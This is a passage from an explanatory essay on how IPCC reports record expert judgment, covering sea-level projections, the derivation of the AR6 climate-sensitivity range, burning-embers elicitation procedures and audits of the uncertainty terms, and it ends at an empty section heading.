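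A review by Clark (2015) found that new projections of ice loss, including from unstable parts of West Antarctica, fell largely within the AR5 range. In 2016, however, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that added two processes. Water can split floating ice shelves along their cracks. Once the shelves are gone, the glaciers behind them may end in cliffs too tall to support their own weight, which collapse one after another as the ice retreats inland. DeConto and Pollard calibrated the model against estimates of sea level in the distant past. A poster by the IPCC (2016) reported their result that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 m by 2500 if emissions continued unabated.

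Expert elicitation produced high values too. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked specialists how much the ice sheets would add by 2100. With 2°C of warming, the median was 26 cm and the 95th percentile 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. The method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test, as Resources' *Iceman Cometh* puts it. The experts also answer questions with known answers, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight in the combined result.

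The IPCC kept these results out of the likely range in AR6 and presented them separately. It wrote that sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models or probabilities to use. The summary's graph shows the high outcome as a dashed line above the shaded likely range. ICCI, a group that works on ice and climate policy, gives the likely range for 2150 under the same emissions as 0.98–1.88 m in its *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*.

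AR6 calls a possibility like this one a "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome". The term is slightly misleading because it also covers outcomes whose probability is poorly known. Confidence in the 2 m projection is low because the evidence is weak or disputed, not because the chance of such a rise is small. Robert Kopp, an AR6 author and a co-author of the elicitation study, told The Independent that further warming increases the odds of crossing thresholds "that we can only poorly project".

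The phrase "cannot be ruled out" in AR6 is hardly more informative than "cannot be excluded" was in 2007. But AR6 also gives the warning a number and a confidence level and shows it on the graph, so a coastal planner who looks up the likely range will probably see the warning too.

### Doubts about the high outcome

A Dartmouth-led study has since challenged the ice-cliff mechanism. The researchers used high-resolution models of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found its rapid collapse this century highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024). Mathieu Morlighem, one of the researchers, emphasised that their projections still showed rapid retreat of the ice sheet.

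If the result holds, it removes much of the modelling support for the 2 m outcome. The expert elicitation still supports it, but took place after the 2016 ice-cliff paper, which may have influenced the experts' answers. However, a study of one glacier cannot rule out rapid loss elsewhere in Antarctica. AR7 will have to keep the outcome, lower it or drop it.

### Recording what authors leave out

The best defence of the AR4 authors is that giving a number would have implied knowledge they did not have. Rahmstorf's criticism partly supports this defence. He objected that they had mixed a poorly founded guess about ice flow with much more reliable estimates, and he wanted the guess removed from the table. Planners also use extreme projections when they design sea walls or consider moving people away from the coast, Morlighem told SciTechDaily, so an inflated figure can waste money and uproot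 communities.

This defence justifies giving no probability, but not dropping the longer-term estimate from 2001 without a prominent explanation. The climate scientist Judith Curry made this point in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), a blog post about the study by O'Reilly and colleagues. She found no misconduct but criticised the failure to identify clearly what had changed since the previous report and why. She wanted each assessment to note such changes explicitly, including any growth in uncertainty.

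The requirement for traceable accounts might not have produced that explanation, because an estimate that authors decide not to make is not a key finding. The AR4 chapter explained the range it published well, including the three assumptions about ice flow, but it did not show how far the experts' own estimates differed or how the authors decided not to publish a spread of them. O'Reilly and colleagues had to reconstruct the decision from interviews and documents years later.

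An omission therefore needs its own entry in the traceable account. For ice flow, the authors could have named the missing process, explained why they could not quantify it, and said whether it was more likely to raise or lower the total. They could also have listed the published estimates they rejected and any estimate they had withdrawn since the last report. None of this would have required them to agree on a probability. The most important part of the entry would still have to appear next to the range in the summary, since few people who quoted the 59 cm would have checked the chapter.

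## Climate sensitivity: one judgment followed from evidence to range

Outsiders had to work out why AR4 dropped an estimate for West Antarctica. In AR6, Working Group I explained another difficult judgment at length, and a reader can check much of the explanation with a pocket calculator. The judgment concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global surface air temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, excluding the slow effects of changing ice sheets. A higher sensitivity means more warming from the same emissions.

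### The ranges in AR5 and AR6

In 1979, a US National Research Council panel proposed a climate sensitivity range of 1.5–4.5°C but gave no probability for it. The AR4 figures below come from the IPCC's *TS.6.4.2 Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity*.

| | Best estimate | Likely range | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | About 3°C | 2–4.5°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C |
| AR5 (2013) | None | 1.5–4.5°C (*high confidence*) | Extremely unlikely below 1°C (*high confidence*); very unlikely above 6°C (*medium confidence*) |
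| AR6 (2021) | 3°C | 2.5–4°C (*high confidence*) | Very likely between 2°C (*high confidence*) and 5°C (*medium confidence*) |

The AR5 summary gave no best estimate, citing in a footnote "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies" (IPCC). On the day of publication, Pearce (2013) wrote on a University of Nottingham blog that this change of approach was perhaps more interesting than the new lower limit.

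The underlying chapter, the IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, explained the disagreement. Studies of observed warming fitted best with values in the lower part of the range, while the climate models that best reproduced today's climate had values in the upper part. The authors lowered the limit from 2°C to 1.5°C because of the warming studies, but warned that these studies also depended on models and that the ocean's uptake of heat remained uncertain. They found no agreed statistical method for combining the evidence. They also did not formally use expert elicitations, because the experts had formed their opinions from the same studies they were assessing in the chapter.

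### Four lines of evidence in AR6

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, assessed four lines of evidence separately before combining them.

**Process understanding** starts from physics. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts of heating per square metre (W/m²). As the surface warms, Earth loses more heat to space, and warming stops when the extra loss equals the extra heating. Adding up the effects of water vapour, clouds, snow and other feedbacks puts the extra loss at an estimated 1.16 W/m² per degree of warming. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C.

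The division also shows why high sensitivities are hard to exclude. The estimate of heat loss has a standard deviation of 0.40 W/m² per degree. Raising the estimate by one standard deviation lowers sensitivity by 0.9°C from the central value, to 2.5°C, but reducing it by the same amount raises sensitivity by 1.8°C, to 5.2°C. The very likely range from this evidence is 2.1–7.7°C.

The chapter is also inconsistent about the uncertainty in the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, ±0.47 W/m². The section on process understanding describes it as one standard deviation, but the executive summary gives the same figure under a general rule that its ranges are "very likely" ones, which would make the standard deviation much smaller. The difference hardly affects the result, because the uncertainty about heat loss is much larger.

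**The instrumental record** covers warming since the nineteenth century. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the surface warmed by 1.03°C. The heating from greenhouse gases and other influences rose by 2.20 W/m², but 0.59 W/m² of this was still accumulating, mostly in the ocean. The warming so far had therefore offset the other 1.61 W/m². Scaling this up to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives:

3.93 × 1.03 ÷ (2.20 − 0.59) = 2.5°C

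This calculation assumes that Earth will keep losing as much extra heat per degree of warming as it has so far. The authors expect it to lose less as the pattern of warming evens out. Past warming has been relatively strong in regions such as the western tropical Pacific, where it increases heat loss efficiently, and relatively weak in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. Two estimates of this "pattern effect" raise the central value to 2.7°C or 3.5°C, and the upper end of the range to 5.9°C or 13.8°C. The authors therefore took only lower limits from the instrumental record, and calculated those as if there were no pattern effect.

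This work also explains much of the disagreement in AR5. A similar calculation from 2013 had given 2.0°C. Forster and colleagues attribute their higher figures to better temperature records, a larger heating effect from carbon dioxide, stronger cooling by aerosols (fine particles, largely from pollution) and the pattern effect.

**Past climates** show how Earth responded to larger changes. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 5–7°C colder than before industrialisation. Averaging studies of that period and of warm periods millions of years ago gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C, and a different selection gives 3.3°C. Studies of the repeated cycles between glacial and warmer periods tend to give higher values, in one case 6.1–11.0°C. The IPCC authors had low confidence in these higher values, partly because the effect of the ice sheets is poorly known.

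**Emergent constraints** are relationships that appear when researchers compare many climate models. For example, models with higher sensitivity tend to show more warming since the 1970s, so the observed warming indicates which sensitivities are plausible. The IPCC authors used studies based on global or near-global measurements, with central values of 2.4–3.3°C. They set aside studies based on low clouds, which mostly gave 3.5–4°C, because these assume that the models represent every other feedback correctly.

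| Evidence | Central value | Likely | Very likely | Extremely likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C | – |
| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5°C | Above 2.2°C | Above 1.8°C | Above 1.6°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | Below 4.5°C | Above 1.5°C | Below 8°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | – | 1.5–5.0°C | – |
| **Combined** | **3°C** | **2.5–4°C** | **2–5°C** | – |

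The glacial-cycle and low-cloud studies both pointed to higher sensitivity. The authors gave physical reasons for discounting them. Those reasons are a good place to start for a critic who suspects the final range is too low.

### Why the authors left out raw model results

Each climate model has its own sensitivity, and earlier IPCC reports used these values directly. Forster and colleagues did not, mainly because models had already contributed to all four lines of evidence, so using their sensitivities as well would have counted the same information twice.

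The models are also a poor statistical sample. Many share code, so twenty models do not provide twenty independent estimates. Developers may adjust or discard a model that gives odd results before publication. The models' sensitivities have not converged over decades of development, and their spread was wider in the generation used for AR6 than in the one before. Some models in that generation had sensitivities above 5°C, partly because of changes in how they represent clouds outside the tropics.

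The authors compared the models with observed warming and with three past climates, and did not reject any model for its sensitivity alone. Models with a sensitivity above 5°C generally warmed too much after 1975, and the few of them that simulated the past climates gave results outside the observed ranges.

### Where judgment sets the numbers

Forster and colleagues set the final range by judgment rather than by formula. They noted what determined each of its outer bounds, as Mastrandrea and colleagues ask of authors who give a range. They rounded the bounds to the nearest 0.5°C, as in earlier reports.

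The IPCC set the lower limit of the very likely range at 2°C because process understanding gave 2.1°C and the instrumental record gave 1.8°C. The upper limit of 5°C came from the emergent constraints. As a check, the IPCC noted that statistically combining the other three lines of evidence gave a similar upper limit.

Little of the evidence bore directly on the likely range, so they put each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the very likely limits of 2°C and 5°C. This gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The method is cruder than a calculation but reasonable. If each side of the distribution followed a normal curve, the likely limits would be 58% of the way from the best estimate to the very likely limits, at about 2.4°C and 4.2°C, which round to the same values at the nearest half degree.

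The chapter explains its best estimate less fully. It states that the evidence supported a value "close to, or at least not inconsistent with, 3°C". Two of the four central values were 3.3°C or higher, and 3.4°C on its own would round to 3.5°C. The other two lines of evidence extend below 3°C, so 3°C is a sensible compromise, but the chapter contains no calculation that leads to it.

The authors also decided against widening the combined range to allow for unknown errors. They had already added uncertainty to individual lines of evidence, and thought it improbable that all four were biased in the same direction. The sea-level authors in the same report made the opposite choice for ice sheets, where they had much less independent evidence.

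### The formal combination

The statistical check came from Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). The 25 authors began the work after a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany, under the World Climate Research Programme. They combined process understanding, historical warming and past climates with Bayes' rule:

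final probability of a value ∝ prior × likelihood from processes × likelihood from historical warming × likelihood from past climates

The prior is the probability given to each value before considering the evidence. "Likelihood" here has its statistical meaning, how well a given sensitivity predicts the evidence, rather than the IPCC's meaning. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

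Suppose only three sensitivities were possible and all three were equally probable at the start. These likelihoods are invented, with the value for 3°C set to 1.

| | 2°C | 3°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Historical warming | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Past climates | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.08 | 1 | 0.108 |
| Final probability | 7% | 84% | 9% |

The evidence from processes alone would give 3°C a probability of only 50%. Combining all three lines of evidence raises it to 84%, although none is strong by itself. The real range could narrow in the same way, without any one decisive discovery.

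Multiplying in this way assumes that the lines of evidence are independent. If the same mistake affects two of them, the resulting range is too narrow. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledged that models helped them interpret all three, so one model error could affect several lines. They tested other priors, allowed for some dependence, and checked how the result changed when they left out an entire line of evidence.

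Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3–4.7°C. Under the tests, these ranges stayed within 2.3–4.5°C and 2.0–5.7°C respectively. These figures are for "effective" sensitivity, which researchers estimate from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In a summary on Skeptical Science, the authors gave a likely range of 2.6–4.1°C for equilibrium sensitivity and a 6–18% chance that it is above 4.5°C.

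The AR6 range is slightly wider than the main calculation, which seems prudent. But the agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation, because Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe co-wrote both the AR6 chapter and the 2020 assessment.

### Following the 5°C limit back

*Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gives the upper limit of 5°C in paragraph A.4.4. IPCC summaries list the supporting sections in curly brackets after each finding, and the AR6 preface calls these references the "line of sight" to the detailed assessment (IPCC). The references for paragraph A.4.4 are 7.4, 7.5 and TS.3.2. TS.3.2 is part of the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, which draws mainly on the chapters' executive summaries and has its own bracketed references.

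Sections 7.4 and 7.5 run to more than 40 pages. The chapter's executive summary is more helpful because it points to Section 7.5.5, where the authors combine the evidence. From there, a reader can trace the upper limit to the section on emergent constraints and a table of seven studies. Six of them give upper limits between 3.7°C and 4.2°C, at or near the 95th percentile. The authors raised the limit to 5°C because many of the studies reused the same models and the method was still new. They did not say how they chose the size of the increase.

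The seventh study may not fit the authors' statement that no emergent-constraint study had a very likely upper limit above 5°C. The table gives it a best estimate of 3.3°C and a 66% range of 2.4–4.5°C. If the upper part of the distribution followed a normal curve, the 95th percentile would be about 5.4°C. The study may have reported a lower figure elsewhere, but the table does not include one.

A reader can therefore find the studies, repeat the main calculations, and see which evidence the authors discounted and why. The chapter presents a collective judgment, as the guidance allows, and does not show how far the authors disagreed with each other, who favoured a wider range, or whether they considered 3.5°C as the best estimate.

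The summary also omits one of the chapter's strongest findings, that sensitivity is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, the lower end of the AR5 range. The report's introductory chapter had quoted that finding in an example of calibrated language, but the IPCC later replaced the example with the summary's wording.

### Separate accounts in the US National Climate Assessment

The US National Climate Assessment, a federal report, makes this kind of checking easier. Each chapter of the fifth edition, published in November 2023, ends with a traceable account for every key message. The accounts all use the same headings, which cover the evidence base, major uncertainties and research gaps, and the reasons for the confidence and likelihood ratings.

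This format saves readers from searching 40 pages for the reasoning and makes an empty or thin entry easy to spot. The heading for uncertainties and gaps also gives authors a place to record something they left out, such as the ice-flow estimate in AR4. But a separate account is easier to write after the fact, as the glacier citation in AR4 was. The AR6 chapter is harder to use, but its reasoning is part of the scientific argument, which shows the equations and the rejected studies.

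The future of the US assessment is in doubt. A 1990 law requires a new edition at least every four years, so the sixth is due in 2027. In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on it. The government website that hosted the earlier editions went offline about two months later.

### Challenges to the AR6 range

Critics have since argued for both lower and higher values. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a review by five authors, including Judith Curry, who had earlier criticised the handling of the West Antarctic estimate. They contrasted the wide spread of sensitivities in climate models, 1.8–5.7°C, with lower and narrower estimates based on data. Forster and colleagues did not use the model spread to set the AR6 range, so it is not an objection to that range.

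The lower estimates from historical warming are more relevant, and the dispute over them is largely about the pattern effect. Rejecting that effect would bring the central value from the instrumental record back to 2.5°C. It would not change the lower limits from that record, which were calculated without the effect. To lower the whole range, a critic would also have to dispute the evidence from processes and past climates.

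In 2022, Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues with a different statistical method and revised inputs. He obtained a median of 2.16°C and a likely range of 1.75–2.7°C. Other researchers can examine each of his changes separately. They could not rework the AR6 range in the same way, because its last steps are judgments.

James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that sensitivity is about 4.5°C, partly because they think the IPCC underestimates how much aerosols have cooled the planet. More aerosol cooling would lower the 2.20 W/m² used in the calculation from historical warming. If aerosols had offset another 0.5 W/m², the result would rise from 2.5°C to about 3.6°C, before any pattern effect. A reader can use the chapter's section on aerosols to judge whether a correction of that size is plausible.

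Another 2025 study, by Gunnar Myhre and colleagues in Science, challenges the low end of the range. Satellites show that Earth has been gaining heat faster since 2001, and models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C failed to reproduce the trend. Forster and colleagues had considered satellite data but thought the record might be too short for reliable estimates of feedbacks. The new result is directly relevant to that judgment, but its significance depends on whether those models failed because of their low sensitivity.

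## The burning embers diagrams: recording expert judgments of risk

Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity, although IPCC authors set its final range by judgment. When Working Group II authors decide how much warming makes a risk "high", their answer also depends on what people count as severe harm. They present these decisions as coloured bars, nicknamed burning embers. Since 2019, some IPCC teams have collected each expert's estimates in writing before the group discusses them.

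### How to read an ember

An ember is usually a vertical bar beside a scale of global warming above pre-industrial levels. Its colour changes from bottom to top as the risk grows. In *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, O’Neill, van Aalst and colleagues define the four levels of risk that AR6 used.

| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
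| Yellow | Moderate | Impacts that they can detect and attribute with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or persistent hazards and limited ability to adapt |

Neighbouring colours blend over the range of temperatures in which the experts place the transition.

The best-known embers show five "Reasons for Concern": risks to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs; extreme weather; the uneven distribution of impacts; total impacts worldwide; and large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. They help governments interpret the UN climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Newer embers cover narrower risks, such as wildfire.

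Authors have to judge the transition temperatures because no dataset contains them. Studies measure different things, such as lost species, flooded homes or economic damage, and authors have to weigh these against each other. They also have to decide where severe harm begins. The final draft of the IPCC's AR6 *Chapter 16 Supplementary Material* defined severe flood risk as more than 100 million people affected. Projections ranged from about 50 million to 150 million people at 2°C of warming, and from 110 million to 330 million at 4°C. With the 100 million threshold, flood risk is severe in some projections at 2°C and in all of them at 4°C. With a threshold of 200 million, it would be severe in none at 2°C and only some at 4°C.

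### From 2001 to AR5

*Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) traces the history of the method and was written partly by people who had helped to make the diagrams. The first embers appeared in 2001, in the Third Assessment. One chapter's writing team debated the literature at their meetings, agreed where the colours should change, and revised the result after review. They did not follow a systematic procedure or document how they reached their judgments. They used white, yellow and red, and avoided green so that no amount of warming would look safe.

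The corresponding AR4 chapter had 19 authors, only two of whom had worked on the 2001 version. The AR4 team listed seven criteria for choosing important risks, including their size, timing and reversibility, but left one, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. Some people still objected that the embers involved too much expert judgment. AR4 described the updated assessment only in words, and the diagram appeared in a journal article in 2009. The article described the results as robust because they had passed three rounds of IPCC review. That is weak support, since the Himalayan glacier claim in the same AR4 volume had also passed review.

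The average midpoint of the change from moderate to high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in AR4. Zommers and colleagues think new research explains most of the differences between reports, but note that a full explanation would need further analysis. The authors and criteria also changed, and without a record of the 2001 reasoning it is hard to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of new evidence.

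AR5 added purple and defined white more strictly, so that a risk counted as moderate only if scientists could attribute its impacts to climate change. The stricter definition probably helps explain why the risk from extreme weather began at slightly higher temperatures than in AR4. Authors across Working Group II also identified 102 key risks, which the ember team used to check its first judgments. AR5 and a follow-up paper attached a confidence level to each transition, but the team still settled the temperatures by consensus.

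### Individual estimates before discussion

The 2010 Guidance Note had suggested that authors write down their own assessments before a group discussion, to guard against converging on one view or anchoring on earlier values. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote that without this step, the group may neglect important views and produce too narrow a range. They also advised teams to notice when members change their minds because of the group, and to allow time to review those changes. A record of each person's initial assessment makes this much easier.

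The authors of the 2019 special report on land turned this advice into a formal expert elicitation. They combined two established methods. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously and revise them after seeing the others' answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion until the experts agree on a distribution. The land team proceeded as follows:

1. It wrote a protocol with rules for choosing experts and a plan for analysing their answers. Eight of the report's authors took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines.
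2. It extracted evidence from more than 300 articles into a shared database and agreed on thresholds for each risk level. For example, a risk was moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land.
3. Each expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons.
4. The organisers removed the names, plotted the estimates and showed them to the group.
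5. The experts could revise their estimates and reasons individually.
6. A facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group reached consensus.

Zommers and colleagues plotted the experts' estimates for one ember, on the stability of food supplies. Between the two individual rounds, the estimates moved closer together for the changes from undetectable to moderate risk and from high to very high. The estimates for the change from moderate to high barely moved, so seeing the other answers did not always produce agreement.

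Zommers and colleagues interpret the narrowing as growing consensus after experts had considered each other's evidence. Deference could also explain some of it. Experts typically went back to the literature when their estimate differed from the others', which put more pressure on a lone dissenter than on the majority. Comparing the written reasons from the two rounds would help show whether new evidence had persuaded the experts.

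The 2019 special report on the oceans used a scoring system instead. It scored factors such as coastal flooding, the density of buildings and other assets, and possible defences, and the total determined the colour. The report gave the criteria and results in detail, but did not use several rounds of independent estimates.

### The procedure in AR6

For AR6, a separate team assessed each Reason for Concern, using a modified version of the land report's procedure. The organisers first settled the research question, the recruitment of experts, the materials and the analysis plan. They then briefed the experts on the risk levels and gave them tables of relevant studies.

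In the first round, each expert worked alone and filled in a form. For every transition, they gave the lowest and highest plausible temperatures and a best estimate, with the true value equally likely to be above or below it. They also gave a confidence level and their reasons, with references. The facilitator returned the anonymised results to the team.

The second round was an online discussion in which everyone knew who was speaking. The organisers asked the experts to think like a "rational impartial observer" and agree on what such a person would conclude from their combined knowledge. The two rounds took about four to six weeks.

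This version was shorter than the land report's because it had no second round of private estimates. Experts therefore had to revise their views in front of colleagues, where a confident speaker can have more influence. The procedure also does less to prevent anchoring than to prevent group convergence. An expert working alone can still look up the values in the last report, and the shared tables of studies could steer everyone towards the same answer. To limit the tables' influence, O'Neill and colleagues urged experts to use their wider knowledge and suggest missing papers. Unlike the organisers of the ice-sheet elicitation, they did not use test questions to give some experts more weight.

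### The results, and one ember in detail

O’Neill and colleagues published the agreed temperatures for all five Reasons for Concern. Each cell below contains the best estimate, the range in brackets and the confidence level.

| Reason for Concern | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.5°C (0.4–0.7), *very high* | 0.9°C (0.7–1.2), *very high* | 1.5°C (1.2–2.0), *high* |
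| Extreme weather | 0.5°C (0.5–0.7), *very high* | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5), *high* | 2.0°C (1.8–2.5), *medium* |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.8°C (0.7–1.0), *high* | 1.8°C (1.5–2.0), *medium* | 3.0°C (2.0–3.5), *medium* |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.3°C (1.0–1.5), *medium* | 2.0°C (1.5–2.5), *medium* | 2.7–3.7°C (2.5–4.5), *medium* |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.9°C (0.7–1.0), *high* | 2.0°C (1.5–2.5), *medium* | No best estimate (2.5–4.0), *low* |

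The ember for large-scale singular events starts to turn yellow at 0.7°C and is fully yellow at 1.0°C. Average warming in 2014–2023 was about 1.2°C, so the world is already in the yellow part. Red begins to appear at 1.5°C, and the change to red is half complete at 2.0°C and finished at 2.5°C. Purple also starts to appear at 2.5°C, so no stretch of the bar is plain red. The IPCC's 2001 report put the change from moderate to high risk at about 5.5°C. Later reports lowered that temperature as evidence about ice sheets and ocean currents accumulated.

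The experts gave no best estimate for the transition from high to very high risk, and their confidence in the range was low. This transition depends partly on people's ability to adapt. AR5, for example, judged that people could adapt to the loss of an ice sheet if it happened slowly, such as over a thousand years. In the final draft of the supplement, the IPCC listed all six experts for this ember as Working Group I authors. They were well placed to judge ice and oceans, but Working Group II covers adaptation.

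The published account of this ember includes the definitions, the question form, the agreed temperatures and confidence levels, and a note about the missing best estimate. The list of studies is in a public archive. But the results table contains only the group's consensus, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts disagreed about the best estimate or all thought the evidence too weak to give one.

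A similar note explains a number in the ember for global aggregate impacts. The experts gave a range of 2.7–3.7°C as their best estimate for the change to very high risk, and the organisers entered its midpoint, 3.2°C, into the drawing software. Without the note, a reader who measured the diagram would assume that 3.2°C was the experts' own estimate.

Each confidence level applies to a particular range, and experts can often raise their confidence by widening the range, just as someone can be surer that a train will arrive within an hour than within five minutes. The land report's experts looked for a compromise between a narrow range and high confidence. A reader who compares confidence levels without the ranges could mistake a vaguer judgment for a better-supported one.

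### Who judges, and by whose values

Critics have asked the IPCC to use more systematic and transparent methods, and to show the full range of experts' assessments and any disagreements. The formal procedures address part of this criticism. Zommers and colleagues accept that both 2019 reports would have benefited from more diverse groups of experts. They also recommend an independent moderator who is neither a chapter author nor a participant.

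AR6 did not follow that recommendation. The three facilitators were two of the chapter's authors, Rachel Warren and Zelina Ibrahim, and its chapter scientist, Rhosanna Jenkins. Warren also led the team on the distribution of impacts. The list of participants combines respondents with subject experts from the facilitation team, so it does not show whether Warren submitted estimates.

A more basic objection is that "high risk" contains a value judgment. O'Neill and colleagues agree that the importance of a risk depends on values, which differ between people and cultures and change over time. They gave the experts four criteria for severity: the magnitude of the harm, its likelihood, its timing, and people's or ecosystems' ability to respond. The criteria don't specify how much weight to give each one. Numerical thresholds like those in the land report are more useful to a critic, who can reject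 a threshold and work out how the ember would change. Zommers and colleagues think even the land report could have stated its measures more clearly.

### All the embers in one database

*Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) gathers the embers from every assessment since 2001 into a public database. Almost 90% of the embers come from AR6 and its special reports. The IPCC has published the underlying numbers only since 2018, so researchers had to measure the older embers from the diagrams, with an error of about 0.1°C.

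Experts assigned high or very high confidence to about 40% of the transitions in the AR6 cycle. They assigned low confidence to about 15%, mostly transitions to very high risk. Past events provide much of the evidence for the transition to moderate risk, while fewer studies cover severe warming.

Marbaix and colleagues also combined 121 embers, leaving out the Reasons for Concern and cases with high adaptation. They numbered the risk levels from 0 to 3, which they acknowledge is partly arbitrary. The typical risk rose from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2°C in the regional embers, and between 1.5°C and 2.3°C in the global ones. Giving each chapter equal weight made little difference.

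Comparisons between individual embers are less reliable. Most chapter authors selected risks that could become severe, but the ocean embers include deep-sea plains, where the experts expected little harm at moderate warming. Many of the highest regional risks are in Australia and New Zealand. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that vulnerable ecosystems such as coral reefs may explain this, but they cannot rule out differences in method.

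The regional embers also cover only about half the world. The Central and South America chapter included a diagram in its second-order draft but not in the final version. The chapter's responses to reviewers give difficulties with the elicitation method as the reason. The published review comments therefore explain an omission that readers who see only the finished diagrams could mistake for low risk.

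The explanations for individual transitions are harder to find than the numbers. The IPCC lists the scope and sources of each chapter's embers in a supplement to the AR6 Technical Summary. For wildfire, it refers readers to one section, one figure and two tables. Some chapters connect their evidence to each transition, while others discuss a risk and present its ember separately. A transition may also have no single explanation, since experts can agree on a temperature for different reasons.

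Marbaix and colleagues want AR7 teams to write a short description of each risk and an explanation of each transition during the elicitation, while the reasons are still fresh. They also ask teams to reuse earlier definitions and methods where possible and to document any changes. Publishing the anonymised first-round estimates would let readers see how much the discussion changed the experts' views.

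## How authors have used the scales: audits of the reports

The judgments on glaciers, ice sheets, climate sensitivity and burning embers are individual cases. To learn how IPCC authors usually apply the scales, researchers have counted the graded terms in whole reports, interviewed authors and given experts test questions. Authors now grade far more statements than they did in 2007, but they still disagree about what the grades mean.

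### Counting the terms

In *Unleashing Expert Judgment in Assessment* (2017), Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues counted the graded terms in AR4 and AR5, using the Summaries for Policymakers and the chapters' executive summaries from all three Working Groups. Several of these researchers had helped write the 2010 guidance. From AR4 to AR5, IPCC authors used more graded terms, relied more on the confidence scale and put fewer low-certainty findings in the Summaries for Policymakers. Author teams combined confidence with likelihood in a range of ways, which they often applied "differently and not transparently".

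In *Confident, Likely, or Both?*, Janzwood (2020) extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions, and also counted terms in the main text of the chapters. The AR4 summaries had averaged 4.3 graded terms per page, while the land and ocean summaries had about 11, nearly all of them confidence levels.

| Share of graded terms in the Summary for Policymakers | Confidence | Evidence and agreement |
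|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C report (2018) | 79.4% | 0% |
| Land report (2019) | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| Ocean report (2019) | 98.5% | 0.5% |

Authors still often rated evidence and agreement in the chapters but dropped these finer distinctions from the summary. "Medium confidence" can mean a few studies that agree or many that conflict, and a reader of the summary cannot tell which. More research would probably help in the first case, while in the second someone has to explain the conflict.

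Low grades were also rarer in the summary than in the chapters. Authors told Janzwood that space in the summary was scarce and that governments could reasonably ask why a low-confidence finding was included. The guidance reserves such findings for areas of major concern. But someone who reads only the summary sees mostly well-supported findings and may think the whole field is equally secure.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, made almost the opposite complaint about Working Group I. They counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in its AR5 volume. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were low or medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average certainty was about the same in the chapters. They called the tone "remarkably conservative"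 and attributed it to the guidance, the complexity of the climate, and political attacks that make scientists wary of overstating anything.

The count by Herrando-Pérez and colleagues leaves out the firmest conclusions, because IPCC authors state these as fact without a grade. For example, AR5 stated as fact that human and natural influences have together added heat to the climate system since the Industrial Revolution. It then graded ten separate contributions, with high or very high confidence in four and low or medium confidence in six. The count includes these ten grades but not the main conclusion. A low average can therefore mean that IPCC authors divided a well-understood subject into many parts that are less certain. The researchers recognise the omission and propose adding a top grade for established facts.

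These counts cannot measure how often a traceable account was missing or impossible to follow. Graded terms are in italics and easy to count, but checking an account means reading the chapter and often its sources, as it did for the 5°C limit on climate sensitivity. The best evidence on missing accounts is authors' own descriptions of how they work.

### How authors arrive at a grade

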